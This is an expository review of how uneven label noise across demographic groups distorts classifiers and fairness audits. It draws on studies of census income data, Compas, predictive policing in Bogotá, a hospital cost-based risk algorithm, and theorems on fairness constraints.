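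Decision trees and XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, mostly resisted the noise. Hu and colleagues explain that trees can split the data by race and sex, which keeps one group's errors from affecting another's predictions. A small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method didn't resist the noise on the income data. In a separate task, predicting who has public health insurance, only logistic regression suffered significantly. The random forest on Adult also did well, consistent with these results for trees.

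However, Hu and colleagues took each group's average difference between prediction and label and multiplied it by the group's share of the test set, rather than counting missed high earners. An average error of 10 points counts as only 0.2 points for Asian people, who are 2% of the data, so a serious error about a small group can look minor. The measure can also miss a failure like the one in the degree example, where the minority's average prediction was exactly right. The Louisiana results are good evidence that noise in one group's labels affects another group's predictions, but we can't tell from them how many high earners the classifier would miss.

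In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 models on 15 datasets, including 1.26 million records of newer census income data. For that dataset, their "biased" noise instead mainly relabelled high earners as low earners within a racial subgroup that made up 28.9% of the records. This is closer to the case of a group whose own records are unreliable.

Across the benchmark, many models still performed well with up to 40% random noise, but much smaller amounts of biased noise considerably reduced performance. For example, 7% biased noise reduced one neural network's ability to rank positives above negatives by 4.4% on average. Unlike the random noise, however, the biased noise affected mainly one subgroup and mainly one kind of label. Jackson and colleagues' comparison therefore can't separate the effect of uneven noise rates from that of one-sided errors, which can lead to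 a wrong classifier even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

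## When the minority's own positives go unrecorded

Suppose the records list 40% of a minority's high earners as low earners, and every other label is correct. If a member of this minority has a true probability of 0.8 of being a high earner, the probability that the records list them as one is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so a classifier that fits the records predicts "low". The missing positives raise the true probability that members of this group need for a "high" prediction from 0.5 to about 0.83.

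This is the more familiar kind of label bias. It is harder to avoid than the harm in the Adult experiment, because a more flexible model only fits the wrong labels more closely.

A rigid model can even do better than a flexible one. In the worked example with degrees, suppose that the majority's labels are correct and the records miss 40% of the minority's high earners. Logistic regression with a single weight for a degree learns that weight mostly from the majority, so it gives minority degree holders a prediction of 0.57, which is on the right side of the threshold. Adding the degree-by-group term lowers the prediction to 0.48, which is on the wrong side. When the majority's labels were noisy, the same term corrected the classification of these people. An analyst who doesn't know whose labels are wrong therefore can't tell whether the term will help or hurt the minority. The shared weight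 also stops protecting minority degree holders if the records miss half of the minority's high earners, because the single-weight model's prediction then falls to 0.49.

### Erasing positives on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues measured this kind of harm in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, and picked a disadvantaged group in each (two groups in Adult). In the training data, they relabelled a fraction f of that group's positives as negative and changed nothing else. They left the test labels unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

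The table gives the average percentage of truly positive examples that the classifiers (logistic regression for the tabular data, neural networks for the images) recognised.

| Positive label | Group with erased positives | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.8 | Everyone else, f = 0 | Everyone else, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Women | 53 | 40 | 7 | 61 | 60 |
| High income (Adult) | Unmarried people | 29 | 22 | 3 | 65 | 65 |
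| No reoffending (Compas) | African Americans | 68 | 55 | 11 | 85 | 33 |
| Low violent crime (US communities) | Non-white communities | 57 | 50 | 25 | 90 | 87 |
| Employed (newer census data) | Non-white people | 79 | 77 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Good credit risk (German loans) | People aged 25 or under | 82 | 78 | 60 | 89 | 82 |
| Chest disease (X-rays) | Women | 44 | 40 | 18 | 46 | 59 |
| Tumour (skin photographs) | People with dark skin | 61 | 53 | 48 | 70 | 69 |

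Relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult as low earners changed only about 0.7% of all training labels, but the share of high-earning women the classifier found fell from 53% to 40%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by only one percentage point.

Random forests were not harmed by noise in the majority's labels, but they did badly here. With f at 0.8, they found 6% of the high-earning women and practically none of the high-earning unmarried people. This is expected, because at that rate nobody in the minority group has more than a 0.2 probability of being recorded as a high earner.

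The classifiers did not have group membership as a feature, so they could treat a group differently only if other features revealed it. Ceccon and colleagues tested how well those features revealed the group by training a second classifier to guess it. Given one random person from each group, this classifier could tell which was which 93% of the time for sex in Adult, but only 69% for race in Compas, a dataset about American criminal defendants. Random guessing would score 50%. As they removed the most revealing features from Adult one by one, label noise widened the gap between women and men less and less.

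Hiding the group leaves the wrong labels in the data, though. In Compas, the harm spread to white defendants, whose true positive rate fell from 85% to 33%. The gap between the groups grew only from 17 to 21 points, so a reader who saw only the gap would think label noise did little damage there. In the employment data, the features also reveal little about race, but non-white people make up only 11% of the records. The correct labels of the other 89% probably kept the predictions for both groups fairly accurate, much like the shared weight in the degree example.

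### Wrong labels compared with missing people

To test the effect of underrepresentation, a common concern about biased data, Ceccon and colleagues deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. Deleting 80% hardly affected the gap in true positive rates in any of the eight comparisons. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in two comparisons, while erasing all of the group's positives widened it significantly in six.

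For women in Adult, the gap was 8 points with the original data. It grew to 21 points when the training data contained no women, and also when it included all the women, with a fifth of the high earners among them mislabelled. This makes sense if high-earning women resemble high-earning men in schooling, occupation and working hours. A classifier trained only on men can then still identify many of them, whereas one trained on the wrong labels learns to treat signs of being a woman as evidence of low income.

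Ceccon and colleagues also found that when a fifth of a group's positives go unrecorded (f = 0.2), the group may be better off absent from the training data than included. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were well within the variation between repetitions. The clearest case was unmarried people in Adult. Leaving them out narrowed the gap by 13 points, but it narrowed the gap by 7 points even with the original labels. The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that a modest amount of label noise can cancel the benefit of including a group. Including women narrowed the gap by 13 points with the original labels but did not narrow it when a fifth of their positives were unrecorded.

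Leaving a group out of training works only if the pattern learned from everyone else applies to that group, and the analyst can't check this without some correctly labelled records from the group. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to leave people out. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records for testing rather than for training.

A more recent study seems to contradict these results. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in Adult, Compas, the German loan data and a dataset on distance-learning students. They trained random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. Accuracy mostly fell as the noise increased, except in Compas, where the trend was less clear. But the difference between groups in true and false positive rates mostly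 stayed flat or shrank.

The two studies differ in the noise they added. Vargas and Delgadillo flipped positives and negatives at the same rate in every group, so no group's positives were more likely to go unrecorded than another's. They also added the noise before setting aside the test data, so they measured the gap against noisy labels. They suspect that a classifier may look fair by this measure when it isn't. Their results don't show that under-recording a minority's positives is harmless, because they didn't test that.

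### Crimes that victims do not report

The experiments so far began with labels the researchers treated as correct. Measuring what is missing from real records requires a second source. For crime, this can be a survey that asks people whether they have been victims and whether they told the police.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used such a survey, in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce questioned about 10,000 people. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims reported the crime.

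Differences in reporting rates can reverse the ranking of two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime but only 13% of the victims had gone to the police, or about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims and 28% of the victims had gone to the police, or about 3.6 reports per 100 residents. Usaquén had more victims for its population, but Kennedy looks more dangerous in police records.

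The survey doesn't locate individual crimes, so Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of them to match the victimisation rates. They then deleted the unreported share in each district and trained a model on the rest. The model resembles the one behind PredPol, a commercial program that American police have used. It assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Every day, the model selected the 50 square kilometres (about 6% of the city) with the highest predicted crime as hot spots for police patrols.

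When trained on all the simulated crimes, the model predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. When trained on reported crimes, it predicted on average 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as an area in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. A much simpler model that averaged past crime counts produced similar disparities.

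When records show no crime where one took place, the error is of the same kind as a positive recorded as a negative, although crime counts are not labels on individuals. The number of hot spots is fixed, so every one that a low-reporting district loses goes to another district. Residents of the low-reporting district then get less protection than they should, and residents of the other district get more police attention than their crime level justifies.

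Earlier critics of predictive policing focused on arrest data, which can create a feedback loop. Police make more arrests wherever they patrol, and the arrests then seem to justify more patrols. Vendors replied that their programs use victims' reports instead. The Bogotá simulation shows that using victims' reports doesn't remove the problem, even when the model is almost ideal for the data and there is no feedback.

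Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate, an obvious correction, brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong places. The correction multiplies every prediction in a district by the same factor, regardless of which streets the missing reports belong to. In Usaquén it counts each reported crime almost eight times, which also magnifies the chance variation in who reported. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a proper correction would need a reporting rate for each square kilometre, which would take hundreds of separate surveys.

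Such detailed data are rare. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. Researchers can also look for areas whose police records differ from those of similar areas, but *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of unrecorded crime.

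Disadvantaged groups do not always report less crime. In the American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. Neighbourhood poverty had no consistent link with reporting. The type of crime mattered more, with national reporting rates in 2018 ranging from 25% for rape and sexual assault to 63% for robbery. The Bogotá study compares districts rather than demographic groups, so it shows how uneven reporting distorts predictions but not which groups are harmed in other cities.

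### Medical costs as a label for medical need

The best-documented real case involves a label that was accurate but measured the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients, and the industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

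The programmes aim to reach the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker patients generally cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients, so the records understated Black patients' need.

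The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original selection harmed the seriously ill Black patients who missed out on extra care.

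The algorithm did not use race as a feature, and it predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with the recorded label would have found almost nothing wrong, and checking the cost figures for mistakes wouldn't have helped, because they were correct.

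Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same features but with different labels, and compared the patients in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

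Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, but it remained well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict. Doctors, who made the final decisions about most patients, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

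The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the features or the training method. But this was possible only because the health records contained a better measure of need. Some datasets have no better measure to use, such as police records, which lack unreported crimes.

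It is not fully clear why Black patients cost less. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle with transport, childcare or time off work. Discrimination by doctors and distrust of medicine may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. This evidence is stronger than the evidence that distrust causes survey errors, because it shows that people's relationship with an institution's staff can change what gets recorded. However, the trial doesn't show whether the difference came from greater trust, better communication or less prejudice.

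### Undiagnosed heart disease in women

A label can also be missing because a doctor did not recognise an illness. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of cardiovascular disease, which doctors are more likely to miss in women than in men. The recorded label is the diagnosis, and the true label is whether the patient has the disease. Tjandra and Wiens cite a 2009 study for the difference between women and men but don't say how large it is, so its possible effect on a classifier can only be illustrated.

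Suppose doctors miss a disease in 30% of the women who have it and 10% of the men who have it. A flexible classifier trained on their records could flag a man but not a woman with the same true risk. If 10% of each sex had the disease, the records would show it in 9% of men and 7% of women, so the lower score for women would seem to reflect a real difference in risk.

If doctors mostly miss the disease in women with unusual symptoms, a classifier trained on their diagnoses will learn to treat those symptoms as a weak sign of disease. It will tend to miss the women doctors already miss, who have the most to gain from a second opinion. Tjandra and Wiens point out that dropping records that look mislabelled could make this worse, because it may remove more women than men from the training data.

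### When it is better to be missed

In each of these medical cases, a positive prediction brings help, so a missed positive harms the patient. Ceccon and colleagues defined the labels in their experiments the same way. In Compas, for example, they counted "did not reoffend" as the positive label, so a missed positive is a person who looks more dangerous than they are.

When a classifier predicts fraud or future crime, a positive prediction brings suspicion or punishment, so under-recording a group's positives can benefit that group. Suppose 40% of the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A judge who relies on a classifier trained on these records will release members of the second group more readily. Members of the first group are worse off by comparison,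 even though their records are more accurate.

Whether a prediction helps or harms someone also depends on how people act on it. A survey that omits many Black recipients of unemployment insurance could lead an agency to overlook Black people both when it offers recipients further help and when it looks for people to investigate for fraud.

Police patrols are the hardest case to judge. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues describe, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in long-standing ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. If patrols work like that, a district the model overlooks loses protection. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence that patrols reduced crime. Where patrols mainly lead to stops and searches, many residents may prefer to be overlooked. Even within one district, an unreported burglary benefits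 the burglar but not the neighbours a patrol might have protected.

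## What fairness measures show when the labels are wrong

To check whether a classifier is fair, auditors usually have to compare its predictions with recorded labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, this comparison can hide unfairness or show unfairness that doesn't exist.

Suppose a clinic scores patients for their risk of a disease, and 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have a recorded diagnosis in each of two groups, A and B. An auditor who checks the score against these records will find it equally accurate in both groups. But if doctors miss 40% of the cases in B and none in A, the recorded diagnoses in B cover only 60% of the actual cases, so 50% of the B patients with this score are ill, compared with 30% of the A patients. A clinic that relies on the score will give both groups of patients the same priority.

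A correct score would do worse in the audit. It would assign these B patients a risk of 0.5, but the auditor would find diagnoses for only 30% of them and naturally conclude that the score overstates the risk in B.

### Equal calibration on recorded labels

The clinic's original score satisfies group sufficiency on the recorded labels but not on the true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens almost whenever noise rates differ between groups. Their theorem covers any number of categories and assumes, as before, that errors within a group depend only on the true label. With two categories, rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded probability shows why. If a share p of the people with a given score have a positive record, then

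true share = (p − b) / (1 − a − b),

where a and b are the group's noise rates. Sufficiency on the recorded labels makes p the same in every group. The true share then usually differs, because a and b do.

| Recorded share of positives | True share, correct labels | True share, 40% of positives missing | True share, 20% of all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
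| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The middle row is an exception. Symmetric noise leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so in that row a group with correct labels and a group with 20% of its labels flipped have the same true share. But two groups with different noise rates can have the same true share at no more than one value of p. To satisfy sufficiency on the true labels as well, a score would need that same recorded share at every value it takes, so it would give no information about who is positive.

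Sufficiency on the recorded labels implies sufficiency on the true labels if the noise rates are the same in every group, but not if they differ. This problem arises even without a fairness rule, because ordinary training already favours sufficiency on the recorded labels.

### Which errors distort the true positive rate

To check equality of opportunity, an auditor has to compute true positive rates over the recorded positives, some of whom may really be negative. If true negatives make up a share w of a group's recorded positives, then

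recorded true positive rate = (1 − w) × true positive rate + w × false positive rate.

Missing positives don't appear in this formula. If the records miss 40% of a group's positives at random, the remaining 60% are still a random sample, and the recorded true positive rate is correct. False positives in the records distort the rate. With the false claims in the 2011 survey data on unemployment insurance, a perfect classifier would have a recorded true positive rate of about 86% for Black people and 93% for white people, so an auditor would report a gap that doesn't exist.

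Positives wrongly recorded as negatives distort the false positive rate instead, because every correct prediction about them counts as a mistake. Equalized odds compares both true and false positive rates, so both kinds of label error can distort it.

### A constraint that rules out the perfect classifier

Besides measuring fairness, developers often require equal rates across groups during training. Wang and colleagues constructed two examples in which this requirement backfires when the labels are noisy.

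In one example, two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, define four kinds of people, and everyone with x₁ = 1 is truly positive. Group A has 25 people of each kind and correct labels. Group B has 100 of each kind, and the records list 70% of its truly negative members as positive.

| x₁, x₂ | True label | A: recorded positive / negative | B: recorded positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | negative | 0 / 25 | 70 / 30 |
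| 0, 1 | negative | 0 / 25 | 70 / 30 |
| 1, 0 | positive | 25 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | positive | 25 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The rule "positive when x₁ = 1" makes no mistakes. Its recorded true positive rate is 100% (50 of 50) in A but 59% (200 of 340) in B, because it correctly rejects 140 people in B who are wrongly recorded as positive. The rule therefore fails a requirement that the recorded rates be equal.

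Wang and colleagues offer the rule "positive when x₂ = 0" as the fair alternative. It accepts 25 of A's 50 recorded positives and 170 of B's 340, or 50% of each. Accuracy on A falls from 100% to 50%, although every label in A is correct.

Predicting "positive" for everyone also meets the constraint and disagrees with 110 recorded labels instead of 250, so they are not quite right to call this rule the best one that meets it. But A is no better off when everyone is predicted positive, because a rule that ignores group membership can equalise the recorded rates here only by accepting as many kinds of true negatives as of true positives, which always leaves A with 50% accuracy.

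The constraint isn't really the cause of A's loss, though, because even without it, B's false labels would lead a learner that cannot see the group to predict "positive" for everyone. If the learner can see the group, the constraint does A no harm, because the learner can classify A perfectly and predict "positive" for all of B, which gives a recorded rate of 100% in both groups.

### Parity on paper

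In the other example, the constraint itself causes the harm. The groups now differ in who is positive, and a quarter of group B's labels are wrong.

| x₁, x₂ | True label in A | True label in B | A: recorded positive / negative | B: recorded positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | negative | negative | 0 / 100 | 75 / 225 |
| 0, 1 | negative | positive | 0 / 100 | 75 / 25 |
| 1, 0 | positive | positive | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
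| 1, 1 | positive | positive | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |

Without a constraint, the best rule that ignores the group is "positive when x₁ = 1". It accepts all of A's recorded positives but only 150 of B's 300. The constraint excludes this rule, so the learner must use a worse one, such as "positive when x₂ = 1", which accepts half of the recorded positives in each group.

The two groups' true positive rates are unequal when measured on the true labels. The new rule finds 100 of A's 200 actual positives and 200 of B's 300, so the rates are 1/2 and 2/3. Only A is worse off in this example, although Wang and colleagues warn that a constraint might make everyone worse off. A's true positive rate falls from 100% to 50%, and half of A's actual negatives now get a positive prediction. B gains nothing, because the old rule also found 200 of its 300 positives.

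The same table shows how a fair classifier can look unfair. A classifier that had access to group membership and made no mistakes would have a recorded true positive rate of 100% in A and 75% in B.

### Theorems about constraints on noisy labels

Wang and colleagues generalise from these examples. Their first theorem concerns two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has symmetric label noise. If a classifier has equal recorded true positive rates in the two groups, its actual true positive rate must equal its actual false positive rate, so it is no better than guessing. The proof relies on the classifier treating the two groups alike. The recorded rate in the clean group is then the actual true positive rate, while the recorded rate in the noisy group is a mixture of the actual true and false positive rates. The two recorded rates can be equal only if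 the actual true and false positive rates are equal.

Developers usually allow a small gap between groups, but this doesn't help much. If half of each group is positive and 30% of the noisy group's labels flip, allowing a gap of 2 percentage points still limits the difference between the true and false positive rates to 2/0.3, or about 7 points.

Another theorem concerns equalized odds. It states that if a classifier satisfies this criterion on the recorded labels, the gap between two groups' true positive rates is

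|recorded true positive rate − recorded false positive rate| × |difference in a|,

and the gap between their false positive rates is the same expression with b in place of a. On this account a more accurate classifier is more unfair, and equal noise rates guarantee equal treatment.

The formula is unreliable because it depends on a faulty lemma. The lemma assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the classifier is equally likely to accept those whose true label is negative and those whose true label is positive. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But the classifier also uses features, which differ with the true label. The lemma fails in their first example, where it puts the perfect rule's true positive rate in B at 59% instead of 100%.

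The warning behind the theorem is still sound and, if anything, too mild. Equal odds on the recorded labels imply equal odds on the true labels only if recorded positives and recorded negatives are each as reliable in one group as in the other. That reliability depends on how common positives are as well as on the noise rates. Suppose 20% of labels flip in both groups, and half of the first group and a tenth of the second are truly positive. If a classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 50% and a recorded false positive rate of 40% in both groups, its actual true positive rate is about 53% in the first group and 75% in the second.

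### The experimental evidence

In a test on real records, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult dataset, left men's labels unchanged, and trained one classifier with an equal-true-positive-rate constraint and one without. The rates they report match their accuracy figures only if "positive" means a low income, so the table converts them to the share of high earners each classifier correctly identified.

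| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| High earners found, women | 47% | 22% |
| High earners found, men | 53% | 16% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

Men lost the most, even though their labels were correct. Since both classifiers learned from the same noisy data, the constraint must have caused the difference. It is less clear how much of it is due to the noise, because women and men in the Adult dataset do differ, and the constraint might have caused losses even with correct labels.

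In a larger comparison, they trained logistic regression under equalized odds on either correct or very noisy labels, then tested it on correct labels. In the Adult dataset, for instance, they flipped 15% of women's positive labels and 45% of their negative ones. For men, the rates were 55% and 35%. The gap in the table is the largest difference between groups in either the true or the false positive rate, in percentage points.

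| Data | Groups | Gap, correct labels | Gap, noisy labels | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 0.5 | 8.4 | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Compas, any arrest | race | 2.3 | 3.0 | 65.2% | 60.7% |
| Compas, any arrest | race and sex | 5.9 | 12.9 | 66.0% | 53.7% |
| Compas, violent crime | race and sex | 0.4 | 7.2 | 60.2% | 52.2% |
| German loans | sex | 0.7 | 2.7 | 74.5% | 70.5% |
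| Law students | race | 0.6 | 2.7 | 90.7% | 90.2% |

The gap grew in every case, sometimes by a lot. Both classifiers were subject to the constraint, so the lost accuracy may come entirely from the noise. But a developer who imposed equalized odds with a 2-point tolerance on the noisy Adult labels would have been wrong to think the classifier met that tolerance.

### When a constraint recovers the better classifier

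Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training on biased labels with an equal-opportunity constraint can produce the same classifier as training on correct labels.

The analysis assumes that group A's labels are correct and that the records miss some of group B's positives at random. Each group has its own best rule. The two rules accept the same share of their groups and are wrong equally often, so positives are equally common in A and B.

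For example, a dataset might contain 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. The best rules accept half of each group, and 80% of the people they accept are truly positive, compared with 20% of those they reject. But the records wrongly mark 40% of B's true positives as negative.

| | People | True positives | Recorded positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best rule accepts | 400 | 320 | 320 |
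| A, best rule rejects | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| B, best rule accepts | 100 | 80 | 48 |
| B, best rule rejects | 100 | 20 | 12 |

Without a constraint, the learner rejects everyone in B, including all 100 people whose true label is positive. Rejecting everyone disagrees with 60 of B's recorded labels, whereas the best rule disagrees with 64.

The best rules have a recorded true positive rate of 80% in both groups (320 out of 400 in A and 48 out of 60 in B), so they satisfy the constraint. Rejecting all of B would satisfy it only if the learner also rejected all of A, which would add 240 mistakes in A to avoid 4 in B. The learner therefore keeps the best rules and finds 80 of B's 100 true positives. The constraint slightly lowers accuracy on the recorded labels but raises B's true accuracy from 50% to 80%.

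Writing s for B's share of the population, e for the best rules' error rate and a for the share of B's positives that go unrecorded, Blum and Stangl's condition for this to work is

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s[(1 − e)(1 − 2a) − e] > 0.

If B is at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, the condition holds no matter how many of B's positives are missing, as long as some remain. A smaller minority is easier to protect because the correct labels in A have more weight.

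Equalized odds would fail here, because the best rules have a recorded false positive rate of 20% in A but 37% in B. The rule accepts 52 of B's 140 recorded negatives, most of whom are actually positives. Blum and Stangl also prove that giving B's recorded positives extra weight, until they are as common as A's, works for this kind of label noise. This reweighting can fail when people are also missing from the data. If half of B's positives are mislabelled and two thirds of its negatives are absent, B's recorded share of positives can already match A's, and the method then changes nothing.

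*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the main result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, but still requires the best classifier in the family to be robust and to be fair on the true labels.

### Simulations with equal groups

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested a different constraint, demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. They simulated data in which true labels were unrelated to group membership, then corrupted the training labels by increasing amounts. They also used the Compas records, treating the recorded outcomes as true. Before adding noise to these records, they dropped some people so that the groups had equal outcome rates.

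The fairer classifiers were more accurate on the true labels than a classifier trained without regard to fairness, and their advantage grew as label noise increased. They were sometimes less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

This result depends heavily on the groups being equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in Compas, the fair classifiers did worse with little label noise and did better only once there was enough of it. They also removed positives of the protected group from the training data. Methods that enforced parity on that data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, but a method that enforced parity on separate, unlabelled records of a representative population did not.

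Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails under label noise, but their argument applies to people missing from the data, so it doesn't contradict these simulations. Changing labels doesn't change how many people a rule accepts, and in the example above the best rules accept half of each group regardless of the recorded labels.

### Why the conclusions differ

Fairness constraints help in Blum and Stangl's setting, even though the noise affects only one group. The explanation therefore can't be, as Wang and colleagues suggest, that constraints help when noise is uniform across groups and harm when it isn't.

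The direction of the errors matters more. Suppose, in the example above, that no true positives are recorded as negative but 40% of B's true negatives are recorded as positive. B then has 140 recorded positives, and the best rule accepts 88 of them. Its recorded true positive rate is therefore 63% in B but still 80% in A. Because these rates differ, the constraint that previously protected the best rules now excludes them. Wang and colleagues' examples and experiments all include false positives.

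The optimistic results also assume that the best classifier is already fair. This may be reasonable for drug offences, where Blum and Stangl point to evidence that groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates, but it isn't for Adult, where high incomes are half as common among African Americans as among everyone else. Demographic parity would require a classifier to predict high incomes equally often for both groups despite that difference. Equal opportunity allows the predicted rates to differ, but the best classifier may still identify a smaller share of one group's high earners than of another's, in which case enforcing equal opportunity reduces accuracy even if every label is correct.

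Blum and Stangl assume that the missing positives are a random sample of all positives. If most of the women whom doctors fail to diagnose have unusual symptoms, and the classifier misses the same women, the true positive rate calculated from the records will be too high for women. An auditor who sees equal rates for women and men would then be wrong to conclude that the classifier detects the disease equally well in both, even though no healthy patient is recorded as sick.

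A developer who wants to use a constraint therefore needs to know roughly who is mislabelled and in which direction. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. propose corrections, but these require an estimate of each group's noise rates.

### How many hidden offences would overturn an audit

An auditor without such an estimate can still ask how much label noise would change the audit's conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where the recorded label is a new arrest and the true label is a new offence. For drug crimes, the paper cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that unequal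 policing is not a major factor.

To keep the analysis simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests and that the records are complete for Black defendants. Some white defendants reoffend without being caught. The researchers vary the number of these hidden reoffenders and make no assumption about their scores.

Their main case is Compas, the commercial tool behind the dataset of the same name. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that it had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same rate of rearrest in both groups. Both sides were right about the records. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool whose scores mean the same thing in each group generally can't also have equal error rates, so many people concluded that the gaps in error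 rates were merely a by-product of that difference.

Fogliato and colleagues show that this reading may be wrong. If hidden reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, both groups would reoffend at the same rate. But under most assumptions about who the hidden reoffenders are, the gaps in error rates would be wider than in the records.

Compas rated 23% of white defendants with no new arrest as high risk, and failed to flag 48% of those who were rearrested. The false negative gap between Black and white defendants can be narrower than recorded only if Compas rated as high risk at least 52% of the white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. The false positive gap can be narrower only if it rated at most 23% of them as high risk. So at most one of the two gaps can be narrower than recorded.

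The finding that Compas scores mean the same in both groups is fragile too. It could fail one standard test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at 7% it would fail whichever defendants they were. Another test compares the groups at each of the ten score levels. The finding fails that test with only 20 hidden reoffenders if they are all at level 8, or with 30 if the hidden reoffenders at each level can number at most a tenth of the recorded ones. The same score would then mean a higher risk for white defendants than for Black ones, so the tool would be biased against Black defendants.

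Label noise can also account for an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The records showed 13,552 reoffenders among 31,607 white offenders. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, the scores would pass the test for this bias. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the tool would widen the difference in how it treats the two groups, and the bias it meant to fix might exist only in the arrest records.

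These figures are the smallest numbers of hidden reoffenders that could change a verdict, assuming they have the scores that affect it most. In Fogliato and colleagues' simulations, hidden reoffenders were scattered across the range of scores, so in practice it would probably take more of them to change a verdict.

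## Learning methods built to tolerate uneven noise

A developer who cannot estimate each group's noise rates can use a learning method that doesn't need them. Several such methods also work without group membership and need only an upper bound on the noise rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need to know even this bound in advance. Each method comes with a proof that the classifier's overall error will be close to the bound. But this guarantee gives small groups very little protection, because a classifier can meet it and still miss every high earner in a minority whose labels are all correct.

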